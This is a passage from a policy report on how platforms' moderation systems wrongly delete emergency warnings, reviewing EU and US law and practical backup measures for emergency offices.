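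Cost is a fair objection for small companies. Keeping five reviewers on duty at all times takes at least 21 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. A company as large as Meta could train existing employees and call them in when fires start. A small platform probably can't, but it could still use the free feed and stop its software from deleting posts that match an active alert.

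Volunteers remain the hardest group to protect because they often post before there is an alert to match. A platform could give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate. That would help the established fire pages that lost posts in 2024, but not a resident who has never posted about a fire and can see flames from the window. That resident is protected mainly by the high threshold for deletion and by quick review. The high threshold means some false reports will stay up, but with a 50-to-1 ratio, that is less harmful than removing accurate ones, provided that other users can correct the false reports.

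### What the law requires

Existing laws give users some rights after a platform removes their content, and require phone companies and broadcasters to carry certain warnings. They do much less to stop a platform from deleting a warning.

#### European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to give reasons for most removals and gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms can't decide these complaints using automation alone. They must handle them in a timely manner, but the law sets no limit in minutes or hours. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind the platform. A volunteer whose wildfire warning was removed could use these rights to clear her account record before the next fire season, but the process is too slow to restore a post during an evacuation.

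National regulators can also appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority, as legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement* explains for Ireland. Because this status does not help restore content, a similar one would be useful for emergency offices that report wrongful removals.

Under Article 36, one of the law's two provisions for crises, the European Commission can require very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to take measures against it. A crisis can include an earthquake or hurricane, according to the recital quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. But the threat must affect the Union or a significant part of it, so a fire in one Greek valley might not qualify. The Commission also has to wait for a recommendation from a board of national regulators, which would be difficult to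 get within two hours.

Article 48 is closer to what a fire office needs because it covers crisis protocols that platforms would draw up and test in advance. The suggested measures, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, include prominently displaying information from authorities and naming a contact for crisis management. But the Commission can only encourage platforms to take part, and the measures don't include protecting users' posts from deletion.

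When negotiators added the crisis mechanism late in the drafting, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and other organisations expressed "serious concerns" about it and about the closed-door talks. Emergency powers over platforms could lead to more removals, but a duty to restore wrongly deleted warnings would carry less of that risk than a power to demand action against harmful content.

Article 110 of the EU's telecoms code, reproduced in *Part III Services*, gave countries with public warning systems until 21 June 2022 to ensure that mobile providers sent warnings to the people concerned. EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, says the practical choices are cell broadcast and text messages to every phone in an area. A country may use an app or another service only if it reaches people, including visitors, equally well. A Facebook page that residents have to follow would not meet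 that standard.

#### United States

The US alerting rules for broadcasters and mobile carriers do not require social media companies to carry warnings or leave them up. A law requiring this would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects companies' choices about what to publish.

The FCC is mainly trying to make the official system more secure and reliable. Stations must reject an alert received over the internet if its signature is invalid, but they may still broadcast one with no signature. In June 2026 the FCC proposed to close that gap. The older alerts that stations pass to each other as audio tones are harder to protect. An earlier advisory group estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to an alert, and each station could add further delay.

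The FCC also asked whether carriers should repeat each phone alert at least once a minute while it is in force. This would help late arrivals and people whose phones briefly lose their signal. Verizon had earlier preferred to limit the repeats to the first 15 minutes.

Congress passed the Mystic Alerts Act, which directs the FCC to add satellites to the phone alert system for when cell towers fail. The law is named after the Texas camp where 27 campers and counsellors died in the July 2025 floods. Foxhall (2026), in *Weather alerts may be sent via satellite under new federal law*, reports that the FCC has a year and a half to write the final rule. Carriers can opt out of using satellites but must tell their customers if they do. The law should help people in places with poor mobile service, such as the Texas Hill Country, but not people who have turned off their alerts.

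Two other bills were pending in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require new cars to have AM radio, which can still carry warnings when phones and the internet fail. The Weather Alert Response and Notification Act would order a study of how well various media, including social media, spread emergency alerts. As described, the study would not cover how often platforms remove warnings, but Congress could add that.

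### What agencies can do themselves

An emergency office can take some precautions without waiting for platforms or Congress. It can give several people control of its Facebook page, so that one disabled personal account doesn't lock everyone out. During a fire, someone should regularly check the page from a phone that isn't logged in, because a post can look normal to its author when other people can no longer see it. The office should also learn each platform's posting limits and keep some of its allowed posts for the worst hours.

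In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued *2026 winter storm guidance for U.S. government websites and social media*, which told federal agencies to link to the responsible agency's page instead of copying its text. This keeps information current because the responsible agency can correct a single page, but if a platform blocks that page, every agency's link to it fails. During an evacuation, a county should therefore put the zone, the instruction and the time in the post itself and then add the link.

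If one program sends a warning to every channel, it should send the phone alert first and continue to the other channels if a social media site rejects the post. A county also needs a second way to send alerts through IPAWS, such as another approved program or an agreement with a neighbouring county, and should practise using it.

At least one warning channel should work without a platform, the internet or a mobile signal. After the 2025 floods, Texas required flood-prone counties in the disaster area to install sirens, and Foxhall reports that the work was still under way in October 2026. People indoors may not hear a siren during a storm. Those who do hear it may not know what to do, so counties have to explain the signal beforehand.

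Radio can give fuller instructions, but a county should check which stations can broadcast them, because the FCC lets a station operate for up to 60 days with broken alerting equipment. The county should also know which stations have generators, who can phone the studio at 3 a.m., and which deputies will drive through neighbourhoods where nobody is listening.
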